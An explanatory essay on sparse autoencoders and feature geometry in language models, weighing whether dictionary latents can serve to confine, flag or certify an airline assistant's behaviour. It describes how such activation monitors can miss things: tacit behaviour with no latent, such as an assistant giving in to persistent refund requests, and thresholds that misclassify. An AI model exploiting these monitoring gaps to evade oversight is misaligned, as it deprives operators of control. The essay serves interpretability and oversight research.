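Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) write in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the *linear representation hypothesis* has historically combined the first two of the four claims, and that its strong form covers every representation in the model. None of the four claims guarantees the next. For example, a model could store a ticket's fare class as a direction that no later layer uses, and it could compute with a thousand directions while also computing in other ways.

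### The case for sparse directions

One reason to expect concepts to be stored as directions is that later layers can easily use them in that form. Much of a layer's computation begins with weighted sums of the activation's entries, and a weighted sum measures how far the activation extends along a direction.

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic added superposition in 2022, with small artificial networks as their model. In the form that Engels and colleagues give, the hypothesis is

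```
x = Σ_i f_i v_i        |v_i · v_j| ≤ δ  for i ≠ j
```

where the v_i are directions of length 1, far more numerous than the dimensions, and few of the strengths f_i are non-zero at once. If this is right, something like an SAE should find recognisable features, and researchers soon found many. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind counts this as a real success, even though he argues against the stronger claims in a 2024 LessWrong post, *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He considers it well established that models represent some concepts as directions.

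In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) made an early attempt to test the sparse-sum claim directly. They fitted sparse sums to activations and estimated the number of features in each activation by dividing the total of the coefficients by the largest coefficient, with a penalty for reconstruction error. For example, coefficients of 4, 4 and 2 count as 2.5 features before the penalty. On artificial data, the estimate was accurate up to about 20 features and levelled off beyond that.

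Deng and colleagues applied the method mainly to token embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer, from BERT, TinyStories and GPT-2-style models. All looked much sparser than random Gaussian data. They checked later layers only in four small BERT models, which also looked sparse throughout. But they warn that the method may fail when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sparse sums then start to look Gaussian. Superposition predicts that features do greatly outnumber dimensions in language models.

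### When can sparse coding recover the true directions?

Even if activations are sparse sums of feature directions, the data may not determine those directions. A dictionary is *identifiable* if the data determine it, apart from trivial differences such as the order of the latents.

Overlap between directions is the main obstacle. Let the *coherence* μ be the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in a dictionary. By a standard result in sparse coding, if an activation is an exact sum of k directions, no other sum of k or fewer gives the same activation as long as

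```
k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2
```

The guarantee covers very few active latents in practice:

| Dictionary | Coherence | Active latents covered |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C in the plane | 0.5 | 1 |
| 16,384 directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible | At least 0.019 | At most 26 |
| Any dictionary with one pair at a similarity of 0.7 | At least 0.7 | 1 |

Real dictionaries belong in the last row, since Zhang and Wang found many pairs that similar. But the formula assumes the worst case, and two nearly parallel latents cause no problems for a message that activates neither.

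*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* therefore restricts the condition to combinations that occur. Take the latents active in either of two observed activations, and let z be any set of values for them. The length of the resulting sum must be close to what it would be if the directions were at right angles:

```
(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖W_dec z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²
```

If two latents with a similarity of 0.7 take the values 1 and −1, then ‖z‖² = 2 but ‖W_dec z‖² = 0.6, so δ must be at least 0.7. The paper proves that the latents' values are nearly identifiable if δ is small enough, the reconstruction is good, and the latents occur in varied enough combinations. It also reports that its trained dictionaries approximately meet the condition.

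Another theorem in the paper shows that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct activations equally well while activating different latents. Most membership tests rely on the encoder, so a perfectly reproducible dictionary wouldn't guarantee a reproducible region. The paper defines identifiability as agreement between training runs, because nobody can check a dictionary against the true features. Agreement is necessary for finding the true features but not sufficient, since two runs can learn the same wrong features.

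*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language models because their features are correlated. As a workaround, it describes fine-tuning the model together with its SAE while pushing the dictionary directions to be orthogonal. The fine-tuned model would have a recoverable dictionary, but this would not show whether the original model had one. That might be enough for an airline that controls its model. However, a dictionary with more latents than the activation space has dimensions can only be approximately orthogonal.

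*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that one can identify features without knowing in advance how many there are, if no activation contains more than a fixed number of them and some other conditions hold. The features identified this way are the minimal set that explains the data, which a real model may or may not use.

The number of latents active at once matters too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, report that an SAE mixes correlated features if its designer allows too few active latents. For example, suppose refunds and complaints lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Half the tokens contain both at strength 1, a quarter contain only refunds and a quarter only complaints. An SAE with two latents may use only one per token:

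| Directions of the two latents | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| The true ones | 0.50 |
| Each tilted 32 degrees towards the other | 0.19 |

Sparsity would make the SAE learn the tilted directions instead of the true features. With two active latents per token, the true directions would give no error.

### Features with more than one dimension

Engels and colleagues challenge the claim that every concept is a single direction. They call a feature with several dimensions *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into two independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, for example, are roughly independent, but the coordinates of a point on a circle restrict each other because x² + y² = 1.

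"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" groups SAE latents with similar directions and examines the activations that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, the activations from one group place the days of the week in order around a circle, and other groups do the same for months and for years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months.

Engels and colleagues tested whether models compute with the circles by using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day, they moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but got only 8 of 49 such questions right, so a model can have a representation without being able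 to use it for the obvious task.

A circle also explains why larger dictionaries can keep finding new latents. An SAE could cover the plane with three directions, but most points would then need two latents with large values. More directions make the description sparser. For evenly spaced latents on a circle of radius 1, the worst cases are:

| Latents on the circle | Squared error with one active latent | Total value if two latents rebuild the point exactly |
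|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| 7 | 0.19 | 1.11 |
| 14 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 28 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

If a concept varies continuously, doubling the number of latents always reduces the error further. This is the tiling that Bhalla and colleagues observed. Their result and the stitching and meta-SAE experiments by Leask and colleagues count against the claim of a complete list of features.

Weekday representations may not vary continuously, however. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth ring through the average activations for the seven days in Llama 3.1 8B and tested the gaps between days. When they moved an activation around the ring at an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between. Mentioning a time of day shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy",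 while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days of the week behave like seven separate states. If so, seven latents are enough, and the weekday circle looks like seven ordinary features that share a plane, much as A, B and C do. The circular order still seems to matter for arithmetic, since Engels and colleagues found that Mistral uses the angle to identify the day. Gupta and colleagues' conclusion may not apply to concepts such as colour, which have real intermediate values. It also rests partly on an assumption that they say needs more work, that a model is least sensitive to changes around naturally occurring activations.

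### Finding the weekend on a circle

Suppose an airline has a rule for weekend flights and wants a latent that detects them. Space the days evenly around a circle of radius 1 and point a direction at the middle of the arc between Saturday and Sunday:

| Day | Angle from the weekend direction | Reading along it |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, Sunday | 26° | 0.90 |
| Friday, Monday | 77° | 0.22 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | 129° | −0.62 |
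| Wednesday | 180° | −1.00 |

A threshold of 0.56 separates weekend days from weekdays perfectly if every day has the same strength. But Engels and colleagues found that strength varies, so the circle is more like a cone. A Friday at three times the usual strength reads 0.67 and is classified as a weekend day, while a Saturday at half strength reads 0.45 and is classified as a weekday.

Context causes more errors. In ordinary web text, Gupta and colleagues found that activations for the same day were scattered around their average by 0.65 of the ring's radius. If that scatter is normally distributed and equal in both directions of the plane, about 23% of Fridays would cross the threshold. Most of the scatter comes from the surrounding text, which shifts all seven days together. Without this shared shift, only about 2% of Fridays would cross. Gupta and colleagues removed it by running each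 text with every day of the week in turn, which would take a lot of compute for a gate. An encoder can correct for some of the context by reading the rest of the activation, and the model may also have a separate direction for weekends outside this plane.

Saturday's position is 0.90 along the weekend direction and 0.43 perpendicular to it. Zeroing the weekend latent would remove the first component and leave a weak activation that is closer to Friday's direction than to any other day's. The model might then treat a Saturday flight as a Friday one.

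The airline would do better with a separate latent for each day, because it could then define "weekend" as a list of two latents. A region can therefore include a concept that has no direction of its own, if the dictionary divides the circle in the right places.

The type of SAE also matters. Hindupur and colleagues argue that each design assumes a particular geometry, so switching designs can hide some concepts and reveal others. A JumpReLU latent's fixed threshold causes the mistake with the strong Friday. With a TopK encoder that has no biases and a latent for each day, Friday's latent is the most active of these at any strength. The same property makes this encoder a poor choice for a concept that depends on strength, such as how much money a customer is asking for.

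### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith calls the combined view the *strong feature hypothesis*. In this view, directions account for everything a model does, and each direction has a meaning that people can understand on its own. A large enough catalogue of features would then describe the model completely. He argues that few researchers defend this view explicitly, but some safety plans depend on it, such as listing every feature and checking whether it is safe. Building an allowed set for a domain is a similar plan on a smaller scale.

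He first objects that a direction may have a function without a simple meaning. A model might keep a counter, for example, as a program does when it repeats a step. The counter would not correspond to anything in the text, so someone who labelled its latent from the passages that activate it would probably get it wrong. A single latent may also play different roles in different computations. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that helped track whether a noun was singular or plural in one task, although the passages that activated them most strongly suggested something more specific.

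His other main argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system can have *tacit* knowledge, which shows in its behavior but isn't stored as a separate item. A chess program might explicitly represent the board but have no feature for the rule that knights move in an L shape, because many small mechanisms together produce legal moves. Some rules must be tacit, because a system that had to look up every rule before applying it would need another rule for using the first one, and so on.

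Some behaviour that an airline wants to prevent may therefore have no latent to forbid. For example, its assistant might tend to approve refunds after a customer has complained three times, even if no part of the activation represents "give in to persistent customers". The tendency could come from how several layers combine ordinary latents for complaints, refunds and politeness. The argument is weaker for subjects such as tax, because tax questions contain words about tax, which the model is likely to represent.

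Critics can reply that nobody has shown how much of a model's knowledge is tacit. Smith accepts that the hypothesis is hard to test experimentally, partly because people can always defend it by defining "feature" more vaguely. In a later review of the post, he says he should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong. He now sees SAEs as useful approximations for exploring a model, not as a way to find its true variables.

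### Does the J-space offer better directions?

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) find directions without training a dictionary. They measure how a small change to an activation affects what the model is likely to say, then average this over 1,000 prompts:

```
J = average of ∂h_final(t') / ∂h(t)        over prompts, tokens t and later tokens t' ≥ t
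direction for word w = row w of W_U J
```

Here h(t) is the activation at token t, h_final is the activation at the last layer, and W_U is the matrix that turns h_final into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Each of these tokens has a direction that makes the model more likely to output it, immediately or later. The *J-space* is the set of activations that are sums of a few of these directions with non-negative weights, usually no more than 25 directions.

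These directions have two advantages over SAE latents. Each comes with a label and is defined causally. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues split each concept's activation pattern into the part inside the J-space, which typically held 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. They had the model think of an item, such as a sport, and replaced one part of its pattern with the corresponding part of another item's pattern. Replacing the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

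The J-space is too small to replace a whole dictionary. It never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations, and Anthropic notes that a model prevented from using it still produces fluent text and recalls simple facts. An allowed set made only of J-space directions would therefore leave most of the model's processing unrestricted. These directions also don't form a true basis, because there are more of them than dimensions, and Gurnee and colleagues call their sparsity limit somewhat arbitrary. They suggest that the directions are a subset of a larger collection of sparse features, but this suggestion assumes that such a collection exists.

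An airline might still use the J-space as an extra alarm. If "tax" or "fake" became active while the assistant was reading a message about baggage, the airline could review the reply before sending it. This would work only for single-token concepts, and not in roughly the first third of the model's layers, where the readings are mostly noise.

### Which uses of a region need a true basis?

One can use a dictionary without believing that it lists the model's real features, much as one can use a map that leaves out most of the streets. How much an operator has to assume depends on the job:

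| Use | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Flag messages that look out of domain | The latents respond differently to messages inside and outside the domain |
| Explain a flagged message | The latents behind the alarm match the concepts in their labels |
| Suppress one subject | The model uses the chosen directions for that subject, and has no other way to use the same knowledge |
| Confine the model to an allowed set | The dictionary captures everything the task needs, and forbidden behaviour requires forbidden latents |
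| Certify that a reply involved no forbidden content | Everything forbidden has a latent, and that latent always fires |

Without a theory of what features are, an operator can still check the first requirement with labelled messages and the second by reading the passages on which each latent fires. The operator can also run experiments on the model to see whether suppressing a subject works in the cases tested.

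Confinement and certification depend on what the dictionary leaves out. Confinement doesn't strictly require the true features, since another complete description might also work, but the operator would have to know it was complete. Testing more messages can reveal gaps but can't prove there are none. If no tax latent fires, the dictionary didn't detect tax, but the model may still have used information about tax that the dictionary doesn't capture.
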